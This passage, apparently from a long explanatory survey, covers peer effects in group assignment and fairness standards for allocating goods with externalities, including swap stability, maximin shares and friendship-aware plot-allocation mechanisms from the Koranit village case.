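One response is to create the unusual groups before estimating peer effects. Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2017), in *Ability Peer Effects in University*, assigned economics undergraduates to tutorial groups with a wide range of ability mixes. Their estimates, as reported in an earlier version of the paper, imply that students of low and medium ability would gain about 0.2 standard deviations if the university grouped students by ability instead of mixing them, while strong students would be unaffected. In a survey, low-ability students in the more uniform groups reported more positive interactions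 with other students. These results fit the gains of the Academy's middle students and are the opposite of what the squadron designers expected for the weakest.

In *Peers as treatments*, Krauth (2025) treats contact with a particular peer or group as a treatment whose effect is unknown and can vary, and argues that ordinary regressions under random assignment can still predict the results of new groupings. The squadron results suggest that such predictions need data on groups like the proposed ones, not just on each part of their makeup separately.

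Others have questioned the original estimate, which came from a regression that treated everyone in a squadron as equally connected. Marray (2024), in *Estimating Spillover Effects from Sampled Connections*, shows that recording the wrong links can bias estimated peer effects upwards or downwards, even if assignment is random, because people missing from the recorded network still affect the outcome. According to Marray, missing study partnerships between high- and low-ability students can help explain the gap between prediction and result at the Academy. However, an overestimate would explain a smaller-than-expected gain more easily than a loss.

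The coefficient also combines two influences. Strong classmates may help because of the abilities they arrive with, or because their good work during the year encourages others, whose work encourages them in turn. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) develops methods to separate the two influences when a school assigns students at random within categories. Separating them would show more about how peers matter, but a planner would still have to predict who will spend time with whom.

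Several economists therefore model how friendships form before modelling their effects. Griffith (2024), in *Random Assignment with Nonrandom Peers*, builds a model in which people decide how strongly to connect with each other, and the resulting network affects outcomes. Griffith estimated the model on data from a randomised study in India and checked its predictions on data not used to fit it. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Classroom Assignment under Endogenous Peer Effects*, use a neural network to model how friendships form, as part of a method for assigning students to classes, with data from Chinese schools. The most convincing test of such a model would be the kind the Academy ran, in which a school uses the model to assign some students and compares them with a control group.

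Friendships may be hard to predict one pair at a time. For *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) helped a Danish technical university assign new students at random to classes of about 30 and social groups of about seven. They tracked calls, texts and meetings through phones they had given to students. Being in the same social group raised two students' chance of forming a link by 32 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%, while being in the same class raised it by only 3 points.

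The social groups worked almost entirely by creating triangles, in which three students all connect with each other. The estimated effect on separate pairs was small and statistically insignificant, but too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The social-group analysis used at most 223 students, because many others signed up late or didn't take part in the phone study.

A model that ignores triangles can predict about the right number of friendships but place them between the wrong people. This matters for assignment because whether two people become friends can depend on a third. Moving one student out of a group may therefore prevent a friendship between two students who stay, and fixed values for pairs cannot represent that effect.

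## 2013 to 2022: the first fairness standards for externalities

The squadron designers wanted to raise one group's grades, and the search for better office plans aimed for the highest total. Neither aim protects an individual who does badly under the resulting assignment. When people care only about what they receive themselves, the oldest such protection is *proportionality*, under which each of $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of what she thinks everything is worth. It doesn't carry over directly to externalities, because people can gain or lose from items they never receive. Most of the standards researchers have proposed instead assume additive externalities and treat the values $V_i(j, x)$ as fixed and known.

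### Proportionality and envy come apart

Brânzei and colleagues studied how to divide a cake, which is researchers' term for a resource that people can cut anywhere, such as land or time on a server. Agent $i$ has a value $V_i(j, X) \ge 0$ for agent $j$ receiving piece $X$. Let $V_i^*$ be agent $i$'s utility in her favorite division, which may give much of the cake to other people. Brânzei and colleagues call a division among $n$ agents proportional if each agent $i$'s utility is at least $V_i^*/n$.

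Without externalities, every envy-free division of the whole cake is also proportional, because someone who likes her own piece at least as much as each of the $n$ pieces must have at least $1/n$ of the total value. With externalities, this fails for three or more agents. Aziz and colleagues give an example with one item, which could be a piano inherited by three siblings. Maya has no use for the piano herself, but she would enjoy hearing Noah play it, so giving it to him is worth 1 to her. Noah and Olga don't care who gets it. If Olga gets it, nobody has swap envy, because Maya could only change who has the piano by swapping with Olga and taking it herself, which is worth nothing to her. But Maya's utility is 0, which is below her proportional share of 1/3.

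Swap stability rules this out, since Maya would gain if Noah and Olga changed places. Brânzei and colleagues proved that swap stability always implies proportionality if the agents receive the whole cake. Let $\pi_k$ be the piece that agent $k$ receives. Swap stability means that, for all $j$ and $k$,

$$V_i(j, \pi_j) + V_i(k, \pi_k) \ge V_i(j, \pi_k) + V_i(k, \pi_j).$$

Adding this up over all $j$ and $k$ gives $2n$ times $i$'s utility on the left. On the right, every agent receives every piece once in each of the two terms. Dividing by $2n$ gives

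$$U_i(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_j V_i(j, \text{whole cake}).$$

The sum is at least $V_i^*$, because even the best division gives each agent only part of the cake.

With two agents, swap stability and swap envy-freeness are the same, so an envy-free division is still proportional. Without externalities, a proportional division between two agents is also envy-free, but with externalities it may not be. Suppose an agent values each half of the cake at 1/2 if she gets it. If the other agent gets it, she values the first half at 1/6 and the second at 1/8. If she gets the first half, her utility is 5/8, which is more than her proportional share of 1/2. She would still rather swap, which would give her 2/3.

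A swap-stable division always exists if values vary continuously along the cake. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that the cake can then be cut into $n$ pieces that are equal under all $n^2$ measures $V_i(j, \cdot)$, so no swap makes any difference to anyone. This takes at most $(n-1)n^2$ cuts, but the theorem gives no method for finding them. Two people can let one cut and the other choose when there are no externalities, but Brânzei and colleagues proved that with externalities, no finite procedure that asks about only one value $V_i(j, \cdot)$ at a time can guarantee even two agents a proportional division of the whole cake. Procedures that ask agents about their best division of a stretch of cake do work.

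Their results also need values to be nonnegative. As they note, that leaves out Coca-Cola's loss when Pepsi gets the best advertising slots.

Another weakness of this version of proportionality is that it can ignore externalities altogether. Suppose an agent values a single item at 1 if she gets it. Her proportional share is $1/n$ if it is worthless to her in anyone else's hands, and still $1/n$ if she would enjoy it just as much there. Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities*, therefore proposed the *average share*,

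$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_j V_i(j, x),$$

which is what agent $i$ would expect if each item went to someone at random. It is $1/n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. The average share is at least as demanding as the proportional share when values are nonnegative, and the proof above shows that swap stability guarantees it too.

With indivisible items, none of these standards can always be met, since two people may both want the only item. Whoever loses out can be compensated with money, or the standard can be weakened.

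### Compensating people with money

Velez took the first route. In this model, $n$ agents divide $n$ objects and a sum of money. Each agent gets one object and some of the money, and can care about the whole assignment. Examples include tasks with salaries, and rooms with shares of the rent (where the amounts are negative). Velez suggests that a manager who assigns tasks and pay without creating swap envy could use the absence of such envy to show that the firm doesn't discriminate.

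Money can remove envy only if there is enough of it and people care enough about it. Velez's *compensation assumption* is that an agent who gets an object but no money is always willing to swap with someone who gets some money. If this holds for at least $n-1$ agents, and externalities are anonymous, an assignment without swap envy exists.

The proof is easiest to picture with three objects. Each point in a triangle represents a way of dividing the money among the objects. We cut the triangle into many tiny triangles and label their corners with the agents' names so that each tiny triangle has all three names. At each corner, we ask the named agent which object she would take under that division. The compensation assumption lets her choose an object that comes with some money. The agent who needn't satisfy the assumption is only asked about points inside the large triangle, where every object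 comes with money. Sperner's lemma then guarantees that in at least one tiny triangle, the three agents choose three different objects. The divisions at its three corners are almost the same, and the differences between them vanish as the triangles shrink.

The question "which object would you take?" only makes sense if an agent doesn't care how the others divide the rest. Velez shows that the theorem can fail when agents do care. Suppose Uma, Vic and Wes are dividing three desks and some money. Wes cares only about money. Vic would pay up to 1 for the window desk and is indifferent between the other two. Uma doesn't care which desk she gets, but loses 2 if Vic gets the window desk.

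Wes must get at least as much money as anyone else, or he would want to swap. Uma must too, because she could swap with Wes without affecting Vic's desk. Vic then has no more money than they do, so he must have the window desk, or he would want to swap with whoever has it. He can have at most 1 less than Uma, or he would give up the window for her money. But then Uma would want to swap with him, because she would lose at most 1 in money and gain 2 by getting him away from the window, so no sum of money solves the problem. The theorem does not cover friendships and rivalries between particular people for the same reason.

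Anonymous externalities still cover some important cases. One is *inequity aversion*, in which people dislike getting less than others and, to a smaller degree, getting more. If $y_j$ is the value that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$'s object and money together, her utility is

$$U_i = y_i - \frac{a_i}{n-1}\sum_{j}\max(y_j - y_i, 0) - \frac{c_i}{n-1}\sum_{j}\max(y_i - y_j, 0),$$

with $0 \le c_i \le a_i$ and $c_i < 1$. If each $y_j$ is just a value for the object plus the money, an assignment without swap envy exists whenever the budget is large enough.

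Another case is irrigation, where some of the water given to one field reaches another. If each farmer gains less than $1/(n-1)$ of a unit from every unit given to someone else, a large enough supply again guarantees an assignment without swap envy. Under this limit, a unit of water is worth more to the farmer who receives it than to all the others combined.

Without externalities, such assignments are always Pareto optimal. Velez proved that this remains true for the irrigated fields under the same limit, and for inequity-averse agents of the kind just described if every $c_i$ is below $(n-1)/n$. It isn't true in general. In one example, the holders of two objects each enjoy the other's losses, and only an equal split of the money avoids swap envy. Taking 50 cents from each of them and giving the dollar to the third person makes that person better off. The two holders are as well off as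 before, because each one's enjoyment of the other's loss offsets their own.

### The maximin share

If there is no money, a common approach is to lower the standard. In 2011 Eric Budish proposed the *maximin share*, which is based on cutting and choosing. An agent imagines dividing the items into $n$ bundles and getting the worst one. Her maximin share is the most she can secure in this way:

$$\text{MMS}_i = \max_{(P_1, \dots, P_n)}\ \min_k\ v_i(P_k),$$

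where the maximum is over all ways to divide the items into $n$ bundles.

Suppose Nora is one of three people dividing five items that she values at 8, 7, 5, 4 and 3. Her proportional share is a third of the total, 27/3 = 9. If she splits the items into bundles worth 8, 7 + 3 = 10 and 5 + 4 = 9, the worst bundle is worth 8. She can't do better, because that would require three bundles worth exactly 9, and no bundle containing the first item is worth 9. Her maximin share is therefore 8. If three people divide a single item, everyone's maximin share is 0, so the standard can still be met.

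Even so, it isn't always possible to give everyone her maximin share. In 2014 Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang found a counterexample, but they also proved that everyone can always get at least 2/3 of her share if the items are goods with additive values. Later work raised this fraction to 3/4, then to 10/13 in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (2025). The best guarantee is now 7/9, according to *Exact MMS Allocations under Personalized Bivalued Valuations* (2026). *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (2026) proves that no fraction above 20/21 is always possible. *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete* (2026) shows that deciding whether everyone can get a full share in a particular problem is as hard as any problem a computer could solve quickly if it got instant answers to questions in NP, the class of problems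 whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

### When a friend's items also count

Suppose Nora, Omar and Petra are dividing three items, which Nora values at 100, 100 and 10. She gets 80% of an item's value if she has it, and 10% if Omar or Petra has it, because they sometimes lend her things.

If Nora ignores what she can borrow, her best division puts each item in its own bundle. The worst bundle gives her $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, which is her ordinary maximin share. But if Omar and Petra get everything, her utility is still $0.1 \times 210 = 21$, so giving her nothing would be more than fair when measured against her ordinary share.

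Ghodsi and colleagues extend the cut-and-choose story to fix this. The agent divides the items into $n$ bundles, and the others then hand out all the bundles, one to each person, in the way that is worst for her. Her *extended maximin share* is

$$\text{EMMS}_i = \max_{(P_1, \dots, P_n)}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_k V_i(\sigma(k), P_k),$$

where $\sigma(k)$ is the person who gets bundle $P_k$. If Nora puts each item in its own bundle, the worst outcome is that she gets the item worth 10. She then has $8 + 0.1 \times 200 = 28$. Any other division leaves at least one bundle empty, and getting it would leave her with only 21. Her extended share is therefore 28, and she can no longer be left out.

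The gap between the two shares can be arbitrarily large, even if the influence of other people is tiny. If the two valuable items were worth 10,000 each, Nora's ordinary share would still be 8, while her extended share would be 2,008.

The extended share is never more than the average share. Rotating the bundles in an agent's best division around the group $n$ times gives each person each bundle once. The agent's average utility over the rotations is her average share, and her worst outcome can't be better than that average. The same argument shows that cutting and choosing still works for two people. The first person divides the items in her best way and gets at least her extended share by definition. The second decides who gets which bundle and gets at least her average share, since she picks the better of the two outcomes.

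For larger groups, Ghodsi and colleagues assume that externalities follow a network. A weight $w_{ji} \ge 0$ describes the influence of agent $j$ on agent $i$, and

$$V_i(j, x) = w_{ji}\, v_i(x), \qquad \sum_j w_{ji} = 1.$$

Nora's weights are 0.8 for herself and 0.1 for each of the others. The model assumes that she gets the same fraction of the value of every item a friend has, which is unrealistic if friends lend some items, such as bicycles, but not others, such as toothbrushes. The model also excludes rivals.

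In the worst assignment of the bundles for $i$, the person with the least influence on $i$ gets the bundle that $i$ values most, the person with the next-least influence gets the bundle she values next most, and so on. Let $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$ be the influences on $i$, and let $b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots \ge b_n$ be her values for the bundles in her best division. Then $\text{EMMS}_i = \sum_k x_k b_k$.

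The best division depends on the weights. Someone who gains only from her own items should make the smallest bundle as large as possible, as usual. But if one person never lends her anything, and she enjoys everyone else's items as much as her own, she should make the *largest* bundle as small as possible, because in the worst case the person who never lends gets it. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a simple method gets at least half of the extended share. It takes the items in decreasing order of value and puts each into the bundle worth least so far.

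### Claiming bundles one at a time

Ghodsi and colleagues call an agent *$\alpha$-self-reliant* if her weight on her own items is at least $\alpha$. They proved that if everyone is $\alpha$-self-reliant, some assignment gives each agent at least $\alpha/2$ of her extended share, which is 40% when $\alpha = 0.8$. With the simple method for dividing items, a computer can quickly find an assignment that guarantees half as much, or 20% in this example.

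In their procedure, each agent starts by expecting a set of items worth at least half of $b_1$, the largest bundle in her best division. The procedure finds the smallest set of items that would satisfy someone, gives it to her, and removes her. Once the departed agents have taken items worth at least half of $b_1$ to a remaining agent, she lowers her expectation to half of $b_2$, and so on.

Nora first expects a set worth 50. If Omar leaves with an item worth 100, she still expects 50, because her second bundle is also worth 100. If Petra then leaves with that bundle, Nora expects 5 and takes the last item. She ends up with 28, her full extended share.

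In general, suppose an agent is expecting half of $b_\ell$ when her turn comes. The departed agents have items that match each of her first $\ell - 1$ bundles to at least half their value. Her extended share assumed that these bundles went to the people with the least influence on her, so she gains at least $\frac12\sum_{k<\ell} x_k b_k$ from what the departed agents actually have. Her own items add at least $\alpha b_\ell / 2$. Since $b_\ell$ is at least as large as all later bundles and the weights add up to 1, $b_\ell \ge \sum_{k \ge \ell} x_k b_k$. Her utility is therefore at least

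$$\frac12\sum_{k<\ell} x_k b_k + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{k\ge\ell} x_k b_k \ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\text{EMMS}_i.$$

Enough must also be left for her to take. The procedure ensures that the departed agents' items are worth no more to her than her first $\ell-1$ bundles plus half of $b_\ell$, which leaves at least the other half. The hard case is when someone leaves with a set worth more to her than all of $b_\ell$. Ghodsi and colleagues show that such a set must be a single item that is also one of her earlier bundles, so she can match the two and rearrange the rest.

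The guarantee is weak, though. Nora is guaranteed 40% of 28, or 11.2, but she would get 21 even if she received nothing. The procedure always gives her an item, but the guarantee would hold even if it didn't. The guarantee also weakens as peers matter more, falling to 10% if people's own items provide only a fifth of what they enjoy.

### When it doesn't matter who else gets an item

A patient who doesn't get a ventilator is harmed whoever gets it instead. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2021), in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities*, study such cases. Agent $i$ has a value $v_i(x)$ for receiving item $x$ and a value $v'_i(x)$ for not receiving it, so her utility is

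$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{x \in \pi_i} v_i(x) + \sum_{x \notin \pi_i} v'_i(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{all } x} v'_i(x)}_{c_i} + \sum_{x \in \pi_i} \big(v_i(x) - v'_i(x)\big).$$

The first term, $c_i$, is her value if she receives nothing, and it is the same under every assignment. The second term depends only on the items she receives. The problem is therefore the same as one without externalities in which she values each item at $w_i(x) = v_i(x) - v'_i(x)$.

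Here is an example from Mishra and colleagues with two agents and two items.

| | If received | If not received | Difference $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, first item | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| Agent 1, second item | 5 | −100 | 105 |
| Agent 2, first item | 5 | −100 | 105 |
| Agent 2, second item | 6 | −1 | 7 |

Going by the first column, agent 1 should get the first item and agent 2 the second. Each would then have a utility of 6 − 100 = −94. Going by the differences, they should swap items, and each would have a utility of 5 − 1 = 4.

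The reduction preserves any standard that compares an agent's utility only with her own utility under other assignments, because $c_i$ appears on both sides and cancels. Mishra and colleagues show this for swap envy-freeness, EF1, EFX, Pareto optimality and the full maximin share. An assignment that maximizes welfare still does so after the reduction, since every assignment's total shifts by the same amount. Existing algorithms for all of these can run unchanged on the differences.

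The average share still applies too, and here swap envy-freeness does imply it. An agent without swap envy does at least as well as she would on average by taking each of the $n$ bundles in turn, and that average is her average share. The argument doesn't apply to the piano example, because Maya cares whether Noah or Olga has the piano.

Standards that compare agents' utilities can fail because agents have different constants. Suppose agent 1 values two items at 8 and 10 if she gets them and −16 and −15 if she doesn't, while agent 2 values them at 5 and 6 if he gets them and −1 and −2 if he doesn't. To make the worse-off agent as well off as possible, agent 1 should get both items, which leaves agent 2 with −3. If they got one each, agent 1 would have −6 or −7. But if only the differences between the values of getting and not getting each item were counted, the same aim would give the first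 item to agent 1 and the second to agent 2.

There may also be no allocation that gives every agent 7/9, or any other positive fraction, of their maximin share. Mishra and colleagues took a known problem with three agents and 12 goods, in which all values are whole numbers, each agent's maximin share is 4,055,000, and no allocation gives every agent that much. They then added losses for not receiving items, so that $c_i$ was −4,055,000 plus at most 0.1, and kept the difference between receiving and not receiving each item the same. Each true maximin share is then slightly above 0, but some agent must end up at −0.9 or lower.

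The trouble is that a fraction depends on where zero is. Mishra and colleagues therefore measure from $c_i$ instead, and for goods require

$$U_i(\pi) - c_i \ \ge\ \alpha\,(\text{MMS}_i - c_i).$$

This condition requires that an agent get at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the improvement from receiving nothing to receiving her maximin share. It is the same as the ordinary condition applied to the differences, so the current guarantee of 7/9 holds. If agents gain from goods that go to others, as with vaccines, $c_i$ is positive and the ordinary fractional guarantee also holds.

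With two agents, "someone else" can only be one person, so the reduction covers every case of additive externalities. With three or more, it does not cover agents who have friends or rivals, because an agent who cares *which* other person gets an item has no single value for not receiving it. When agent $i$ considers swapping with agent $j$, the relevant difference for item $x$ is $V_i(i, x) - V_i(j, x)$, which depends on $j$. She therefore has a separate list of item values for each person she might envy, while the standard algorithms use one list per agent.

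## 2019 to 2021: plots of land and the neighbours who come with them

Additive externalities can represent Maya's wish for Noah to have the piano, but not her wish for him to live next door, because whether he does depends on her plot as well as his. Around 2020, several computer scientists studied this kind of peer effect by adding a map of the items to the assignment problem.

Massand and Simon (2019), in *Graphical One-Sided Markets*, use two networks. One joins items that are close together, such as plots that share a border. The other joins people, weighted by how much one gains or loses from having the other nearby. Each person gets one item, and her utility follows the earlier formula for peers on adjacent items, except that a neighbour can also lower her utility.

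### Swaps that never end

In this model, an assignment is exchange stable if no two agents would both gain by swapping items. Sometimes no such assignment exists. For example, suppose a village has a western and an eastern cluster of three plots each, and the plots in a cluster all border each other. Six people are numbered in a circle. Each cares only about living near the person before her, not about which plot she gets, so 2 wants to be near 1, and 1 wants to be near 6.

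Suppose people 1, 2 and 3 start in the west and 4, 5 and 6 in the east. Then 1 and 4 swap, because 1 wants to join 6 and 4 wants to join 3. That leaves 2 without 1 and 5 without 4, so 2 and 5 swap. Now 3 and 6 swap for the same reason. The original groups are back together, but each is now on the other side of the village, and the swaps start again. Massand and Simon checked all ten ways of splitting the six people and found a pair who would swap in each.

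If the two people in every pair value each other equally, the swapping must end. As with the university houses of Bodine-Baron and colleagues, every swap raises the sum of all plot values and friendships, counting each friendship once. But each swap may raise it only slightly. Massand and Simon proved that finding an exchange-stable assignment is PLS-complete, even if all plots are equally good. In a PLS problem, the task is to find a solution that no small change improves, and it is easy to check whether a small change improves a given solution. A fast method for any PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PLS.

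The proof starts from a known problem of this class, which is to split the points of a network into two groups so that moving any single point would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Massand and Simon turn each point into two people who value each other very highly and live on opposite sides of a street, where every plot counts as a neighbour of every plot on the other side. When the two people swap plots, the point changes groups. In the worst case, swapping one pair at a time takes exponentially many steps.

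The problem is easy if everyone has ties to at most two other people and all plots are equally good, but it is PLS-complete again if people can have six ties. *Graphical One-Sided Markets with Exchange Costs* (2023) adds a cost or reward for swapping and finds that the problem is then PLS-hard even if people can have at most five ties.

If ties can be one-sided, it is NP-complete even to decide whether an exchange-stable assignment exists. But one always exists and is easy to find in a strict hierarchy, where people care about the location of those above them but not of those below. People choose items in order of rank, so each person can see where everyone who matters to her has settled and take the best item left.

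No group can improve on the result by trading among themselves. The highest-ranked member of such a group would have to take an item from someone who chose after her, but she could have chosen that item herself. Massand and Simon conclude that the core is never empty in a hierarchy. They believed the same was true when ties are mutual and equally strong, but could not prove it.

### The village of Koranit

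Friends usually care about each other, so one of them has to choose first without knowing where the other will live. Elkind and Tsang, with Neel Patel and Yair Zick, came across this problem in Koranit, a village in northern Israel that had received permission to expand. It had 35 new plots of about the same size and price, and Zick's sister was one of the buyers. Some buyers wanted to be near the village centre, while others wanted a mountain view or level ground for a garden. The law barred buyers from paying each other for plots, so rents or side payments could not determine who got which plot.

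In their model, having a neighbour never makes a buyer worse off, and each buyer values each plot between 0 and 1. Friendship is always mutual, but one friend may value it more than the other.

Maximising welfare is NP-hard here even if all plots and all friendships are worth the same. Suppose the friendships form a single ring, so that each person has two friends. Everyone can live next to both friends only if some round trip through the village visits every plot once and always moves between neighbouring plots. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, as with the cheap routes between factories.

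Elkind and Tsang therefore assume that each buyer has at most one friend among the others. They think this is realistic because a plot is a commitment for decades, and few households would choose one just to live near several other households. This assumption makes the problem easy when all plots are equally good. The village only has to solve a matching problem, finding as many non-overlapping pairs of adjacent plots as possible, and then assign pairs of friends to them.

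The problem becomes NP-hard again when plots differ in value, even if all but some isolated plots lie along one road. In the proof, each pair of friends has two isolated plots that suit them perfectly, and several places along the road where they would like their plots just as much and also be neighbours. These places overlap with those of other pairs. The planner must give as many pairs as possible one of their places, with at most one per pair. This is the same as choosing non-touching stretches of a road, all of different colours, which was already known to be NP-hard.

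A simple method still guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare. It computes two assignments and keeps the better one.

The first assignment, $\pi_1$, is based only on friendships. It gives as many non-overlapping pairs of adjacent plots as possible to the pairs of friends who value each other most in total. The second, $\pi_2$, maximises the total value of the plots without regard to friendships.

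Now take any assignment $\pi$. Since nobody has two friends, the friends who are neighbours under $\pi$ occupy non-overlapping pairs of plots. There can't be more such pairs than in $\pi_1$, and they can't value each other more, so the friendships in $\pi$ are worth at most the welfare of $\pi_1$. The plots in $\pi$ are worth at most the welfare of $\pi_2$. Writing $W$ for welfare,

$$W(\pi) \le W(\pi_1) + W(\pi_2) \le 2\max\{W(\pi_1), W(\pi_2)\}.$$

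### Choosing before one's friend

That method requires the village to know what every plot and friendship is worth to each buyer, and buyers might exaggerate. An alternative is serial dictatorship, in which buyers choose plots in turn. If none of them are friends, each can just take the best plot left. The next example, from Elkind and Tsang, shows what happens when some are friends. Four plots lie in order along a road, and the buyers choose in the order of the table. Ruth and Uri are friends, as are Saul and Tal, and living next to a friend is worth 0.4.

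| Buyer | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Saul | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tal | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uri | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth likes plot 1 best. If she takes it, Saul must choose between plots 2 and 3. He prefers plot 2, but Tal would then take plot 4 and leave him without a friend next door. If he takes plot 3, Tal takes plot 2, and Saul gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Uri is left with plot 4, far from Ruth, who gets only 0.5.

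If Ruth takes plot 2, then Saul takes plot 3, Tal takes plot 4, and Uri gets plot 1, next to Ruth. Ruth gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so plot 2 is her best choice. To see that, she has to know what Saul and Tal think of the plots, that they are friends, and the order of choosing. If the village kept the order secret, she would have to work through all six possible orders of the other three.

Even with perfect forecasting, the result is inefficient. Ruth and Uri would both gain by swapping, since each likes the other's plot better and they would still be neighbours. Total welfare would rise from 2.7 to 3.4, the highest possible. Ruth can't reach this allocation on her own because if she leaves plot 2 for Uri, Tal takes it first.

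### Letting the friend choose next

Things are simpler if friends choose one after the other. In the first procedure Elkind and Tsang consider, which I'll call *choose-together*, a randomly drawn buyer takes a plot and may name a friend, who chooses next. If buyers can't lie about who their friends are, each needs to know only her own preferences and her friend's.

But the friend might not choose an adjacent plot. Suppose there are three plots, one on a hill and two next to each other on a lane. Lior and Mika are friends and value being neighbours at 0.5. Lior chooses first.

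| Buyer | Hill | Lane A | Lane B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lior | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mika | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Natan | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Lior would take Lane A if Mika then took Lane B. But Mika would take the hill instead, because it is worth 1 to her, while Lane B with Lior next door is worth only 0.9. So Lior takes the hill, Mika gets Lane B, and Natan gets Lane A. Their utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. All three would be better off with Lior on Lane A, Mika on Lane B and Natan on the hill, which would give them utilities of 1.4, 0.9 and 1.

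Lior can bring this about by taking Lane A and falsely naming Natan as his friend. Natan then takes the hill, and Mika has to take Lane B. The lie happens to help everybody here, but it means that choose-together isn't *friendship-truthful*. A procedure is friendship-truthful if nobody can ever gain by misreporting her friendships, whatever the others report and choose.

Both problems disappear if every friendship is worth more than any plot. A named friend then always takes an adjacent plot if there is one. Elkind and Tsang proved that choose-together is friendship-truthful in this case, and also Pareto optimal as long as nobody is indifferent between plots.

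### Making the friend live next door

The second procedure, *choose-adjacent*, has one more rule. If the first friend takes a plot with a free plot next to it, the friend she names must take a plot next to hers. In the example, Lior can now safely take Lane A and name Mika, and everyone gets the better outcome. Mika benefits from this restriction because Lior would not have taken Lane A if Mika could still have taken the hill.

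Choose-adjacent is friendship-truthful however much friendships are worth, and it is again Pareto optimal if there are no ties. If it were not Pareto optimal in that case, some other assignment would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Everyone who chooses before the first person to gain must then have the same plot in both assignments.

If she chose before her friend, the plots they get in the other assignment were both free on her turn. She could have taken hers, and if the two plots are adjacent, the rule would have put her friend next to her, so she can't do better. If her friend chose first and had her move in next door, she could gain only by moving away, which would make her friend worse off. If her friend chose first but took a plot with no free plot next to it, she could choose freely and already has the best plot that was left.

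Lying about friendships doesn't help because an honest buyer who chooses before her friend can already get the best free plot, or the best one with room for her friend next door. She can do this without knowing her friend's preferences.

The friend may not like it, though. Suppose only two plots in the village are adjacent, and one of them is next to a rubbish dump. Everyone values that plot at 0 and all the others at 1, and living next to a friend is worth 0.1. If the first buyer has a friend, she takes the good plot beside the bad one and names him. She gains 0.1, but he gets the worst plot in the village.

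The efficiency standards allow this. Somebody has to take the two plots next to the dump, and total welfare is as high as possible when a pair of friends takes them. But the friend, who lost his chance of a good plot only because somebody liked him, has swap envy toward everyone else.

Elkind and Tsang tried letting the invited friend decline. A friend who declined could go back into the draw, keep their original place in the queue, or go to the end of it. The mechanism is no longer friendship-truthful under any of these three rules. In their example, Gil has taken plot 2 of four along a road, which is worth 1 to him. His friend Hana values plot 4 at 1 and living next to Gil at only 0.2, so she would decline his invitation and probably get plot 4 later.

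If Gil names Ido instead, Ido gladly takes plot 1. Hana and the fourth buyer now both want plot 4, and if Hana loses she has to live on plot 3, next to Gil. Under the version with a new draw, this happens half the time and gives Gil 1.1 on average, compared with about 1.03 if he is honest. (Elkind and Tsang put the honest figure at 1, but Hana also ends up on plot 3 in one of the six orders in which the others might choose.)

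*Distributed course allocation with asymmetric friendships* (2023) adapts the model to students who want to take courses with friends. Each student takes several courses, whereas each buyer in Koranit gets one plot. A student may want to study with someone who doesn't feel the same way, and some students may not want to name their friends because the answers could reveal who is popular. The procedure is therefore distributed, so students don't have to report their friendships to a school office.

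### How much welfare the procedures guarantee

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, so Elkind and Tsang also compared total welfare with the best possible. They assumed every plot is worth 0 or 1 to each buyer and every friendship is worth the same amount $\varphi$. Without friendships, a serial dictatorship that skips people who value none of the remaining plots comes within a factor of 1.45 of the best possible welfare.

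Friendships can make things much worse. Suppose there are $n$ buyers, only two of them are friends, and only two plots are adjacent. One of those two plots is worth 1 to everybody, and all other plots are worth 0. Each friend values living next to the other at 100. The best assignment puts the friends on the adjacent plots, for a total of $1 + 2 \times 100 = 201$. (Both the preprint and the later version of the paper print 202, but only one of the two plots is worth anything.)

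Under choose-together, the friends get these plots only if one of them is drawn first, because anyone else would take the valuable plot. This happens with probability $2/n$, so expected welfare is $1 + 400/n$, which is 5 with 100 buyers.

The village could avoid this by letting friends choose first. In this *friends-first* procedure, buyers name their friends at the start, and a friendship counts if both people report it. Randomly drawn pairs of friends then choose plots while two adjacent plots are free. But two strangers could claim to be friends to get an earlier turn, so the guarantees for this procedure assume that everyone is honest about friendships.

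| | $\varphi < 1$ | $\varphi > 1$ | $\varphi = 0.1$ | $\varphi = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends-first guarantees at least | $\frac{\varphi}{4\varphi+4}$ | $\frac14$ | 1/44 | 1/4 |
| Choose-adjacent guarantees at least | $\frac{\varphi}{4\varphi+4}$ | $\frac{1}{2\varphi+2}$ | 1/44 | 1/202 |
| No procedure truthful about plots can guarantee more than | $\frac{2\varphi}{2\varphi+1}$ | $\frac{2\varphi}{2\varphi+1}$ | 1/6 | 200/201 |

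The entries are shares of the best possible welfare. The choose-adjacent row is for a version that sends friendless buyers to the back of the queue if they value none of the remaining plots.

Elkind and Tsang write in the abstract of the published paper that good approximations are possible only if agents value friendships highly. That is true of friends-first, but the guarantee for the friendship-truthful procedure gets worse as friendships become more valuable. The example with 201 shows that this guarantee couldn't be much better, because the welfare from choose-adjacent there approaches 1/201 of the best possible as the number of buyers grows.

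When friendships are worth nothing, a truthful procedure can come within a factor of 1.45 of the optimum. Oddly, the last row implies that if friendships are worth a tiny amount, no truthful procedure can guarantee more than a tiny share of the optimum, even if the village knows who everyone's friends are.

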